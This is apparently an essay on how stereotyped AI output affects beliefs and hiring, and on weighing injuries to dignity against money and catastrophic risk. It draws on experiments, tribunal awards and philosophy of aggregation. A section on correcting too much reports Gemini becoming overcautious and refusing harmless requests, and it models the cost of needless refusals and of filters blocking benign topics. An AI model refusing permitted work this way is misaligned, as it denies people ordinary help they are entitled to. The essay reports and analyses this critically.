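AlDahoul and colleagues describe higher estimates as more biased and lower ones as less biased. But a set with one face from each of six races can also mislead if most of the country's journalists are white. The procedure may also have exaggerated the effects. Participants had to note each man's facial hair just before estimating how many men have beards, so they could easily have guessed the question's purpose.

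Pictures from a search engine have a similar effect. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had 423 Americans use Google. Some searched for images of 22 occupations, some searched for news text about them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from -1 (female) to 1 (male). The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was -0.32 in the text group and -0.62 in the image group.

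Reading text had no detectable effect compared with searching for apples. One reason is that an article about an occupation can easily omit gender, which is seldom possible in a photograph of a person. A generated story about a nurse usually needs a pronoun, so it may have more influence than a news article. When Guilbeault and colleagues compared only descriptions that indicated a gender, images were still linked to stronger associations than text, but the gap was small (0.41 versus 0.35).

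### Choosing whom to hire

A mistaken estimate does more damage if it affects who gets a job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested whether it does, using four trades that most Americans know nothing about: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). Their 130 participants saw a page of image results for each trade, with either nine men to every woman or equal numbers. They then chose between a man and a woman for a job in that trade.

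Participants were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose the woman if they had seen equal numbers of men and women, a very large effect for one page of pictures. About two-thirds of the effect seemed to come from changes in participants' idea of who typically does the job.

It is less clear that the male-dominated pages did any harm. Before seeing any pictures, participants guessed that a peruker was more likely to be a man. The male-dominated pages barely changed this guess, while the balanced ones reversed it. In a second experiment, with 137 people, male-dominated pages did make the guess more male. But nobody chose between candidates before seeing pictures, so the hiring result shows only that the two kinds of page had different effects. Each participant also saw both kinds, for different trades, and may have noticed the contrast. A recruiter with two CVs to read would probably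 rely less on a vague idea of what wig-makers look like.

Participants in the study by Alvero and colleagues did see written qualifications, and the effect was smaller. Very attractive AI-generated faces reduced the share of real candidates who got an interview by about five percentage points, as described earlier. Participants also rated the real candidates 0.15 points less hireable and 0.17 points less trustworthy. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect, but they were much less attractive than the AI faces, so the result may have little to do with AI itself.

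This experiment found a loss for real candidates in general, not for a stereotyped group. Outside the laboratory, the loss might be unequal. When Alvero and colleagues audited 27 image generators, faces from prompts for Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian people scored lowest for attractiveness on all three automated measures. If company websites fill up with such pictures, Black applicants might suffer more from the comparison than white ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

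### Text and repeated exposure

Much of what people ask chatbots for is text, but few experiments have tested the effects of stereotyped text. According to *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), there is little evidence on whether a model's gender bias passes into people's own writing. The paper cites research by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased language models shifted participants' opinions and how they allocated resources. This suggests that biased text can influence decisions, though the effect may differ for stories, because people may expect a chatbot to argue about politics but not expect a story to make an argument.

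*Contaminated Collaboration* studies gender bias through a laboratory experiment in which students write a career plan. It compares a deliberately biased writing assistant with a neutral one and with a control condition, and prevents students from using other AI tools. A design like this can show whether the assistant's bias appears in what students write, but it can't as easily show whether their own views change, because a student may accept a sentence about a caring female nurse just to finish the task.

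*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) tests beliefs more directly. More than 1,200 people read stereotyped and counter-stereotyped statements in the style of social media posts, then answered questions designed to measure their implicit and explicit gender bias. But the study mainly tests whether rebuttals written by ChatGPT weaken stereotypes, so it is more a test of a remedy than of the harm.

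The best evidence on repetition comes from another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, which tested judgements of facial expressions rather than social groups. People judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people chose "sad" for 53 per cent of them. A model trained on these answers classified 65 per cent as sad. Fifty new participants then did the task 300 times, seeing the model's answer after giving their own. They called 50.7 per cent of the sets sad in the first block of trials and 61.4 per cent in the last. Another 50 people, who saw answers from human participants instead, showed no such drift.

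So repeated contact with a biased system can compound its effect, at least within an hour or so. But the comparison with bedtime stories is loose, because the participants were trying to get an answer right and the model's answers kept contradicting theirs, whereas a story doesn't correct a child's judgments. Participants who thought the model was a person also drifted less. AlDahoul and colleagues found that labels made no difference, but the two results are compatible, because people may well believe that an AI system is good at reading faces without believing that it is a better guide than an artist to what accountants are like.

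Sim and colleagues found tentative evidence of a longer-term effect. In their first two studies, participants who used image generators more often agreed more with sexist statements and with the idea that men are more brilliant. The correlations in the second study ranged from .13 to .21. But the researchers did not assign this use, so people who already held such views may have used image generators more.

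### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate beliefs about how common something is from opinions about what people are like. Six pictures of male accountants are weak evidence about how many accountants are men, and almost no evidence about whether women can do the job. Experiments that measured beliefs about who does a job mostly found an effect, while those that measured beliefs about women's competence or brilliance found none, or one that faded on repetition. Distress is a separate effect, since a woman can resent a stereotype without coming to believe it.

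The strength of people's existing beliefs also matters. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people estimate the share of men in a job from all the examples they remember. Someone who remembers 1,000 physicists, 800 of them men, and only five perukers, four of them men, would estimate 80 per cent for both. After seeing ten more pictures of each, half of them women, they would estimate 79.7 per cent for physicists (805 out of 1,010) and 60 per cent for perukers (9 out of 15). This may be why Vlasceanu and Amodio found such a large effect with obscure trades, and Sim and colleagues found such small ones with familiar jobs.

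The model also explains why stereotyped pictures often change beliefs less than balanced ones do. If nine of the ten new perukers are men, the estimate rises only from 80 to about 87 per cent, because the pictures mostly confirm what the person already thought. An experiment may therefore find that stereotyped output has almost no effect on a belief that such pictures helped to create. It may also find no effect because the output adds nothing to what people have learned elsewhere, and these experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.

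The choice of comparison group therefore matters. Sim and colleagues compared stereotyped pictures with pictures of objects, which is the right comparison for finding out whether using the generator made people worse. Vlasceanu and Amodio compared male-dominated results with balanced ones. That comparison suits a developer deciding whether to change a model, because the developer is choosing between two kinds of picture. The effect could be small in the first comparison and large in the second.

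Most of the tests also took place minutes after the exposure. Guilbeault and colleagues retested people three days later and found that only those who had searched for images still showed significantly more implicit bias than the control group. They treat their implicit results as suggestive because the scores had been less stable across their studies than people's explicit ratings. Sim and colleagues retested some participants after about ten weeks but showed them no more pictures in between, so they could measure only how long the effect of a single session lasts, not the effect of seeing such pictures every week.

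### What a decisive long-term study would need

A convincing study would need the help of a company with many users. The company could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of a model for a year. One would be the existing model, and the other would differ only by portraying groups more evenly and with fewer stereotypes when a user asks for people without specifying their identity. No participant would see worse output than they already do, which removes the main ethical objection. The researchers would first have to check which way the existing model is skewed, since some recent models make nearly every chief executive a woman.

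The researchers should then compare all participants by the version they received. Grouping them by the stories they requested would again compare people who wanted hostile stories with people who didn't. Several months in, the researchers could measure the outcomes suggested earlier, such as hiring decisions, job applications and children's ideas of who can be the hero. The hiring test should look like an unrelated task. Members of the portrayed groups could also report their distress in short diaries.

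The effect to look for is small. A lifetime of heavier television viewing goes with a correlation of about .1, equivalent to roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and a year with one model should do less than that. Yet a difference of only 0.1 can cost a large group tens of thousands of interviews, as the earlier example showed. A decisive study should therefore be able to detect a difference of about 0.05. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, by the usual test, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

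*n = 15.7 / d²*

For *d* = 0.3, the effect size Sim and colleagues planned for, this gives about 175 people per group. For *d* = 0.1 it gives 1,570, and for *d* = 0.05 it gives 6,280, or about 12,600 across both groups. If a quarter of participants dropped out over the year, the researchers would need to recruit nearly 17,000.

They would also need participants who regularly ask for stories or pictures of people. Suppose only one user in ten ever does, and the effect on those users is 0.05. The average effect over all users would be 0.005, and detecting it would take 100 times as many participants as detecting an effect of 0.05. Enrolling teachers, parents and designers who make such requests every week would be much cheaper.

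Even this study would miss part of the harm, because both groups would still see the same advertisements and schoolbooks. To measure the effect of generated pictures that everyone sees, researchers would have to randomise whole schools or towns. Pupils in the same school resemble and influence one another, so a thousand pupils in two schools provide far less information than a thousand users assigned individually. Such a trial would need many schools, and probably the cooperation of an education ministry.

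## Whether injury to dignity can be compared with money and lost opportunities

Such a trial might find that the fairer version of the model does people a little good. The company would still have to decide whether the improvement was worth its cost, and whether the money would do more good spent on a tool that screens job applicants. Both decisions require comparing an injury to dignity with money or lost opportunities. People have tried to do this by working backwards from the cost of a remedy, looking at what tribunals award, and asking what people would pay.

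### Working backwards from the cost

In 2010 the United States adopted new accessibility standards for buildings. One requires single-user toilet rooms to have enough space for someone to move sideways from a wheelchair onto the toilet, which is the safest way and often makes a helper unnecessary. The commentary in the Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services* (2010) describes this as one of the most expensive changes. The department could price some of the benefits, mainly the time people would save. Subtracting these left a net cost of $32.6 million a year for rooms with doors that open outwards, but the department had no price for safety, independence or the avoidance of stigma and humiliation.

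The officials therefore used break-even analysis, calculating how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth for a measure to justify its cost. They estimated that people with the relevant disabilities would use the improved rooms 677 million times a year. Dividing $32.6 million by 677 million gives just under 5 cents a visit. The officials judged that people would value the unpriced benefits at much more than that.

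Rooms with doors that open inwards are rarer and cost more to alter. Dividing their net cost of $19.14 million by 8.7 million visits gave about $2.20 a visit. The officials thought this was close to the true value for wheelchair users, and probably a little below it. That judgment is much less secure than the judgment that avoiding humiliation in a toilet is worth more than 5 cents, which almost anyone would accept. To judge the $2.20 figure, the officials needed to know roughly how much avoiding the humiliation was worth, and they had only their own experience to go on.

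The choice of unit also affects how large the result sounds. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, largely approves of the Justice Department's method, but he warns in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) that sums per visit can mislead. An employee who uses such a room twice a day, 300 days a year, makes 600 visits, so $2 a visit comes to $1,200 a year. The same problem appears in the Department's full analysis, which he reprints. The requirement for outward-opening doors breaks even at just under 5 cents per use, at less than a cent per visit to a building with such a room, or at 7 cents a year for every American.

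### What tribunals award for hurt feelings

British employment tribunals do set sums for indignities. A worker who wins a discrimination claim can receive money for injury to feelings as well as compensation for financial loss, which has no upper limit, as the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Discrimination* (2026) explains. Tribunals choose the first sum from three ranges called the Vento bands, after a case from 2002. The Employment Tribunals' *Eighth Addendum to Presidential Guidance* (2026) gives the bands for claims presented since 6 April 2026:

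- £1,300 to £12,600 for less serious cases, such as a single incident
- £12,600 to £37,700 for serious cases that don't merit the top band
- £37,700 to £62,900 for the most serious cases, such as a long campaign of harassment, with more for the most exceptional

Some of these cases resemble a demeaning portrayal. The law firm Kingsley Napley describes one in which an army chef's line manager in the Falkland Islands called him a racist name while they were watching a football match. A tribunal awarded the chef £12,000 for injury to feelings, but an appeal tribunal halved the award.

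The bands come from the case of Angela Vento, a trainee police officer in West Yorkshire whose colleagues bullied her because she was a woman and whose force then dismissed her. Under the Court of Appeal's decision in *Vento v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2002), she received £165,829 for lost future earnings, about nine times the £18,000 she received for injury to feelings. She also received £9,000 for psychiatric harm and £5,000 for the police's high-handed behaviour.

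The nine-to-one ratio depends on who valued the injury to feelings and on a forecast of Vento's career, so it does not show that losing a career is nine times as bad as being humiliated. The first tribunal had awarded £50,000 for feelings, which makes the ratio about three to one. The award for earnings was based on a 75 per cent chance that Vento would stay in the police until she retired. An appeal tribunal saw no good reason to go so far above 9 per cent, the proportion of women leaving the force who had served more than 18 years. With a 9 per cent chance, the first tribunal's method would have given her about £20,000 for lost earnings, roughly the same as the final award for feelings, even though her colleagues' treatment of her would have been just as humiliating.

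The two sums also come from different kinds of reasoning. A tribunal estimates lost earnings from pay and probabilities, but it sets the award for hurt feelings largely by convention. The Court of Appeal called turning hurt feelings into money "an artificial exercise". It cut Vento's award partly because the original total for feelings and psychiatric harm exceeded the guideline for total deafness with loss of speech, and it added that the cut didn't mean it took the discrimination less seriously. Official statistics don't give a more typical ratio either. According to the law firm MFMac (2025), the median award for race discrimination in 2023–24 was £10,253 and the average £29,532, but these figures don't separate feelings from earnings.

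The awards show that a legal system can add the two kinds of loss together, and can value humiliation at thousands of pounds even if the victim loses no pay. But they are no use for pricing a brief encounter with a stereotype. Tribunals compensate identified workers for unlawful treatment by an employer, and the minimum award was set for those cases. The Court of Appeal advised against awards below £500 because a very small sum would not properly recognise the injury. Applying the current minimum of £1,300 to 100 million people who each saw one stereotyped picture would give an absurd total of £130 billion.

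### Asking people what they would pay

Economists usually price things that nobody sells by estimating what people would pay for them. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (Frank and Sunstein, 2001) describes the two standard methods: inferring the sum from behaviour, such as the extra wages people demand for dangerous work, or asking people in a survey.

The Justice Department tried using the first method to value avoiding stigma. One study had found that about 80 per cent of disabled people used a separate dial-a-ride service when ordinary public transport was also available. The analysts supposed that the other 20 per cent might be avoiding the stigma of a separate vehicle. They divided 1 by 0.8 and concluded that avoiding stigma made people's time worth 25 per cent more. This is ingenious but not very convincing, because the 20 per cent may have had other reasons, as the analysts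 admitted, and many of the 80 per cent may have hated the stigma but needed the ride. The Department left the premium out of its main estimate.

A developer could ask how much more people would pay for a chatbot that never demeaned them. But people can offer only what they can afford. Sunstein points out that prisoners have little money, so their willingness to pay to avoid rape would hardly capture how bad it is. Likewise, Roma might offer less than bankers to avoid the same contempt, although it probably does Roma more harm. Frank and Sunstein give another reason why the sums are often too low. People offer less for safety when paying for it would leave them able to buy less of other things than their neighbours, but if everyone has to pay, nobody falls behind. For this reason, they thought the government should raise its value for preventing one death from about $4 million to between $4.7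 million and $7 million.

It is also unclear whose offers should count. In *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue that people can suffer a real loss when something offends their moral commitments, even if it happens to others, and that regulators should measure this loss by asking what people would pay. This would count the concern of people outside the demeaned group, but it might also count what prejudiced viewers would pay never to see a man in lipstick, so someone would again have to decide which feelings to exclude.

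Finally, charging people for respect seems misguided. Suppose wheelchair users would each pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help. Sunstein says it would make little sense to provide access and then send them the bill, because the law exists to protect them from discrimination whether or not they would pay. He suggests the $200 might be a minimum value for that access, or a starting point.

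### Whether dignity should have a price

The legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky thinks better surveys would not solve the problem. She gives three reasons against putting a price on dignity in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* (2014).

She first argues that dignity is hard to separate from other goods. The 5 cents in the toilet calculation covered safety, independence and avoided humiliation. If a survey had found that people would pay a dollar, nobody could say how much of it was for dignity. She accepts that life, health and the environment raise similar problems, but thinks dignity is harder to isolate. Donations to save a park plausibly show what people will pay for the park, whereas dignity overlaps with liberty and equality.

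Bayefsky's second reason, which she considers more serious, is that any price, however high, gives dignity the wrong kind of value. A commodity's price is supposed to be equivalent to it, so nothing is lost in the exchange. But if a government decides that protecting dignity would cost too much, she thinks it should recognise that something important has been lost. She compares pricing dignity to telling a stranger in the street that their child is worth no more than $8 million. The remark would be insulting, but her main objection is that whoever says it misunderstands what sort of good a child is.

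Her third reason is that people tend to take a price set in one context and use it in another. An official with a figure for humiliation in a toilet might apply it to humiliation in a prison, though the two could be very different. This seems an especially good reason for caution about AI, because a company might well want one figure for every demeaning output in every product.

Bayefsky would instead have officials describe what kind of indignity is at stake in a particular setting and how grave it is, so that the public can argue about it. For a model that writes school exercises, they might write that Roma pupils of nine or ten will read story after story in which the child who fails has a name like theirs, and will do so in front of classmates and with a teacher's apparent approval. A developer would learn more from this than from a stereotyping score. She still wouldn't know whether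 to spend $20 million on the problem, but Bayefsky could reply that a number would only appear to settle that question.

Sunstein agrees that human goods differ in kind and that money can't express what each is worth. He defends pricing on practical grounds. A government that spends $5 million and no more on a goal has made a trade-off, whether or not it admits it. Stating the sum makes decisions more consistent and lets other people challenge them. Families likewise decide how much to spend on safety, leisure and their children without thinking these are the same sort of thing.

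Sunstein also tries to make break-even analysis more disciplined. He says officials should look for a minimum or maximum value for the unpriced benefit, and compare the benefit with harms that already have a price. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued lower respiratory symptoms at about $20, an emergency visit for asthma at $430, and a non-fatal heart attack at roughly $100,000 to $200,000. Sunstein concedes that without bounds or comparisons, the analysis may be little better than a hunch, though it at least shows what information is missing.

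Bayefsky and Sunstein disagree less than it may seem. Bayefsky does not object to comparing a cost in dollars with an injury that has no price, and she accepts that the cost will sometimes outweigh the injury. Her point about entanglement is a weak objection to break-even analysis, because wider toilet rooms provide safety, independence and dignity together, and officials need only decide whether the combined benefits are worth the money. It would be a mistake to take the 5 cents out of that decision and treat it as the price of avoiding humiliation. A developer could reasonably do the calculation as Sunstein recommends, describe the injury as Bayefsky recommends, and use the result only for the decision at hand.

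Tribunals award money for indignity, which is harder for her to explain. She replies that damages have other purposes, such as deterring future offenders. That fits some awards, but under the principles the Court of Appeal adopted in *Vento*, awards must compensate the victim without punishing the offender.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company could spend $20 million a year to reduce demeaning portrayals. People see 10 billion of its models' outputs in that year, and 2 per cent of these demean somebody, which makes 200 million exposures. The new measures prevent half of them, so people avoid 100 million exposures. The break-even value of each is

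*$20,000,000 ÷ (10,000,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5) = $0.20*

The measures are worth their cost if avoiding an average exposure is worth at least 20 cents. The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Exposures avoided | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 20 cents |
| 10 per cent of outputs are demeaning | 500 million | 4 cents |
| 0.2 per cent of outputs are demeaning | 10 million | $2 |
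| The measures prevent only a tenth of exposures | 20 million | $1 |
| Outputs seen, demeaning share and success rate all halve | 12.5 million | $1.60 |

A company could find some of these inputs in its own logs, but the number of exposures each person avoids also matters. If 50 million people avoid two exposures each, the measures cost 40 cents a person. If the same total is concentrated among 100,000 people, each avoids 1,000 exposures and the measures cost $200 a person.

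Twenty cents is a hundredth of the $20 that the Environmental Protection Agency assigned to symptoms such as a cough. Most people would surely put up with a hundredth of a cough to avoid having a chatbot insult their ethnic group. It is much less clear that another picture of a male engineer is that bad, since most viewers won't notice anything wrong. The mix of mild and serious exposures therefore matters more than the average. If one in ten of the avoided exposures is a vicious insult, and avoiding each insult is worth $2, then avoiding these 10 million insults justifies the whole $20 million, even if the other 90 million exposures do no harm.

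The calculation can also include effects on jobs. In the earlier invented example about older workers, 20,000 exposures led to two lost jobs, or one in 10,000. At that rate, avoiding 100 million exposures would save 10,000 jobs at $2,000 each. That cost seems low, but it depends on three uncertain proportions. Halving all three raises it to $16,000 a job, and doubling them lowers it to $250. If the jobs are included, the 20 cents should exclude them so that they aren't counted twice.

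### Comparison with lost callbacks

Discrimination in hiring seems much easier to measure. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to call applicants for a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications to real American job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and of White Americans in the other.

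GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. At that rate, a million Black applicants would lose 21,200 callbacks. An earlier field experiment found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters at 108 large American companies, or 16,000 callbacks per million Black applicants.

Turning callbacks into money takes more assumptions. If one callback in ten leads to a job, and the job is worth $5,000 more to the applicant than their alternative, then a callback is worth $500 on average and the lost callbacks come to $10.6 million per million Black applicants. A $20 million programme that removed the gap would break even at about 1.9 million Black applicants. These inputs are invented too, but employers' records and wage data could replace them, while no comparable data exist for the 20 cents.

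The $500 omits the indignity of being rejected because of one's name, and even the lowest Vento award is worth more than $500. But the total also overstates the loss in one way. If an employer makes a fixed number of calls, somebody else gets each callback that a Black applicant loses. Much of the harm then lies in who loses and why, so even the part of the comparison that looked purely financial involves equal standing.

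The results for newer models make the comparison less one-sided. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) reported on 40,726 requests to five current models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the callback gap was 0.2 points on a base of 56 per cent, which chance could easily explain. When the models ranked candidates, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did.

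Both studies indicated race only through names, so a model might still react to dialect, photographs or a gap in employment. Even so, if a company's hiring tool shows no detectable racial gap, spending $20 million on the tool may achieve little, and the money might do more good if it stopped a popular chatbot from insulting people. Allocative harm doesn't always deserve priority just because it is easier to count. Allocative and representational harms can also be hard to separate, as the hiring experiment with image search suggested.

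### The costs of correcting too much

The $20 million covers only what the company spends. A correction can also make a model worse. In the best-known example, from February 2024, Google's Gemini responded to requests for German soldiers of 1943 with pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Within days, Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google restored the feature later that year with a newer model.

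Even a low rate of needless refusals can change the result of a break-even analysis. In the example above, suppose the new measures also make the models wrongly refuse 0.1 per cent of 10 billion requests, and that each refusal costs a user 50 cents in time and annoyance. The 10 million refusals add $5 million to the cost, so the break-even value rises from 20 to 25 cents. If the models wrongly refuse 1 per cent, the refusals cost $50 million, more than the measures themselves, and the break-even value rises to 70 cents.

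Some of these costs are also injuries to dignity. A filter that treats the word "Muslim" as a warning sign may block a request to write about a Muslim wedding, and so leave out the people it is supposed to protect. *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, points out that he uses dignity only to increase the benefits of a regulation, and asks what officials should do when dignity is at stake on both sides. Break-even analysis offers no good way to decide, because the costs as well as the benefits then include an injury without a price. The newer hiring models may present a similar problem. Gao and colleagues suspect that training meant to remove a bias against Black applicants produced the preference for them, and they consider both the bias and the preference unfair.

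Correction can also provoke political opposition. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, partly in response to an AI model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies only to models the government buys. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on carrying it out and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

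A developer that hopes to sell to the government will reasonably count the risk of losing a contract. If correcting stereotypes adds a 5 per cent chance of losing a contract worth $100 million in profit, the expected cost to the company is $5 million. But if a rival wins the contract, society may lose little or nothing. The order therefore affects the company's costs, but it is not evidence of how much harm stereotypes or their correction do.

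A correction aimed only at contemptuous portrayals would reduce most of these drawbacks. It would not have changed the pictures of German soldiers of 1943, because someone who asks for one isn't asking for an insult. It would also not change the bedtime stories that have hardly any female characters. Changing those requires choosing how many female characters there should be, and the benefit of each changed story is far less certain.

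## Whether many small injuries can outweigh a small chance of catastrophe

Suppose a company can stop its chatbot from insulting people at a cost of 20 cents per insult prevented. Someone worried about engineered pathogens may object that the money should be spent on preventing a disaster, because no number of insults could be as bad as mass death. Whether that is right depends partly on the ethics of aggregation, which concerns whether many small harms can together outweigh a large one. Philosophers have mostly discussed this using headaches as the small harm.

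### Headaches and a death

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues in small steps that some finite number of mild headaches would be worse than one early death. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but surely not worse than billions of them. A broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but enough sprains would be worse than one broken ankle. The steps continue through more serious injuries to severe mutilation, and enough mutilations would be worse than one death. If all these comparisons hold and "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then enough headaches are worse than a death.

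The same steps apply to insults. Enough passing insults might be worse than one person's miserable week, enough miserable weeks might be worse than one person's year of depression, and so on up to a death.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails or give up transitivity. Norcross thinks both options are bad. Rejecting the last step means accepting that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Without transitivity, there may be no best choice. He imagines a runaway trolley whose driver must allow one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs and the death worse than the headaches, then whichever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

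Norcross also thinks most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the country is obliged to have one. He considers several ways to distinguish this from killing someone to prevent headaches. One is that the victims chose to travel by road, but some are children, and others die from the extra air pollution. Another is that killing is worse than letting die, but that would block the argument only if killing one person were worse than letting everyone die. A company that chose an insult filter over a pathogen test would, like a legislature that leaves the speed limit alone, be failing to prevent deaths rather than killing anyone.

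However, the speed limit is weaker evidence than it seems. Most drivers get a small benefit in return for a tiny extra risk, so they could accept that trade for their own sakes without believing that other people's combined convenience outweighs a stranger's life. People who don't drive but die from the pollution are an exception, but voters probably seldom think of them.

### The worker in the transmitter room

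The best-known example on the other side comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, quoted in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006). Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting "extremely painful shocks". Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon expects readers to agree that they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

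Scanlon used to explain this by comparing people's objections one at a time. No single viewer's complaint about missing part of a match is nearly as strong as Jones's complaint about the shocks, so the number of viewers doesn't matter. But this method gives strange results in other cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, based on Derek Parfit's work, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people each suffer it for one day less. The one person has a stronger complaint than any of the million, so under this method we would have to let the million suffer.

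Scanlon now says that ruling out aggregation altogether was a mistake. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) allows different people's reasons to be added together, but only if they are relevant to the decision. The viewers' enjoyment isn't relevant while Jones is in pain, but it is relevant to scheduling routine maintenance, which the station should do when few people are watching. Similarly, a developer choosing between two insult filters should count the insults each would prevent, even if those insults would count for nothing against a life.

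He admits that he has no general account of relevance, but he thinks it depends on how people are related as well as on how much they stand to lose. A company that sells story-writing software to a school might then owe the pupils a kind of consideration that it doesn't owe strangers.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve offers a more definite rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims, in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). A person's claim to help is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. Under this rule, we should ignore claims that are too weak compared with the strongest competing claim, then choose the option that satisfies the remaining claims with the greatest total strength.

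Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are too weak to weigh against a stranger's greater need by asking which ones a person could permissibly put before that need. A man may use his own resources to save himself from paraplegia rather than to save a stranger's life, but he may not let the stranger die to spare himself a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

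Many people seem to agree. In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 64 per cent of 532 respondents gave this pair of answers. Another 31 per cent thought that no number of either condition could outweigh a young adult's life, and 4 per cent thought that enough of either could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is a poor guide to wider opinion.

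Reading one nasty joke from a chatbot is a harm much closer to a headache than to paraplegia, and nobody may let a stranger die to avoid it. So under Voorhoeve's rule, the harm to a trillion people who each read one such joke would not outweigh a single death, whereas Norcross would say that some number of jokes must outweigh it.

Voorhoeve's rule can produce an awkward circular ranking. Suppose a company could fund one of three projects, which would prevent one death, thousands of ruined careers, or billions of insults. The ruined careers might be serious enough to outweigh the death, and the insults might be serious enough to outweigh the careers, but the insults can't outweigh the death. Like the trolley driver, the company then has a stronger reason to choose another option whichever one it picks. It could avoid this by rejecting one of the comparisons, but each looks reasonable by itself.

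### Many portrayals in one life

Adding up harms to one person is much less controversial than adding up harms to different people, because she bears all of them. Scanlon gives the example of pollution, which defenders of hate speech restrictions also cite.

Suppose a Roma woman sees five contemptuous portrayals of Roma a week from age 10 to 70, or 15,600 in all. At 20 cents each they come to $3,120, but multiplying is probably the wrong way to measure her loss. She might stop noticing them, or they might together convince her at 17 that university isn't for people like her. Voorhoeve's test should apply to the whole loss. Many people would think she may save herself from a life shut out of education and decent work, even if she could have saved a stranger's life instead. If they are right, enough losses like hers could outweigh a death. A lifetime of seeing male engineers in pictures seems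 unlikely to pass the test, unless it keeps someone out of a career.

This makes repeated contempt towards the same people much more important than the same number of insults spread thinly.

But the woman's claim on any one developer is only for the difference it could make. If its model produces 5 per cent of the portrayals, fixing the model removes 780 of them, which may change her life very little. Twenty developers with equal shares could each make this argument, and if they all acted on it, none of the portrayals would be removed.

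In his discussion of pollution, Scanlon argues that where an established rule protects everyone from the combined harm of many small acts, breaking it is wrong even if the single act does almost no harm. Where there is no such rule yet, he thinks people should help establish one as well as behave well themselves. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer should fix its own model and also press for a standard that its competitors would follow. That could take little money or effort, so it need not take much away from work on catastrophic risks.

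### An exchange rate between insults and deaths

Someone who agrees with Norcross can try to calculate how many insults are as bad as a given chance of disaster. That requires a price for reducing the risk of death. American officials use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

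Now take a billion exposures to demeaning portrayals and suppose that avoiding each is worth 20 cents. That figure was the break-even value in the earlier invented example, so it is only a placeholder here. The sum is

*1,000,000,000 × $0.20 = $200,000,000*

*$200,000,000 ÷ $14,200,000 ≈ 14.1 statistical lives*

*14.1 ÷ 1,000,000 deaths ≈ 0.000014, or 1 in 71,000*

By this method, preventing the billion exposures is worth as much as cutting the probability of a million-death disaster by 1 in 71,000, for example from 1 per cent to about 0.9986 per cent. The table shows how changing one input affects the result.

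| Change to the example | Equivalent in statistical lives | Matching cut in the probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 1 in 71,000 |
| Avoiding an exposure is worth 2 cents | 1.4 | 1 in 710,000 |
| Avoiding an exposure is worth $2 | 141 | 1 in 7,100 |
| A statistical life is worth $7.1 million | 28.2 | 1 in 35,500 |
| The disaster kills 100,000 people | 14.1 | 1 in 7,100 |
| The disaster kills all 8 billion people | 14.1 | 1 in 568 million |

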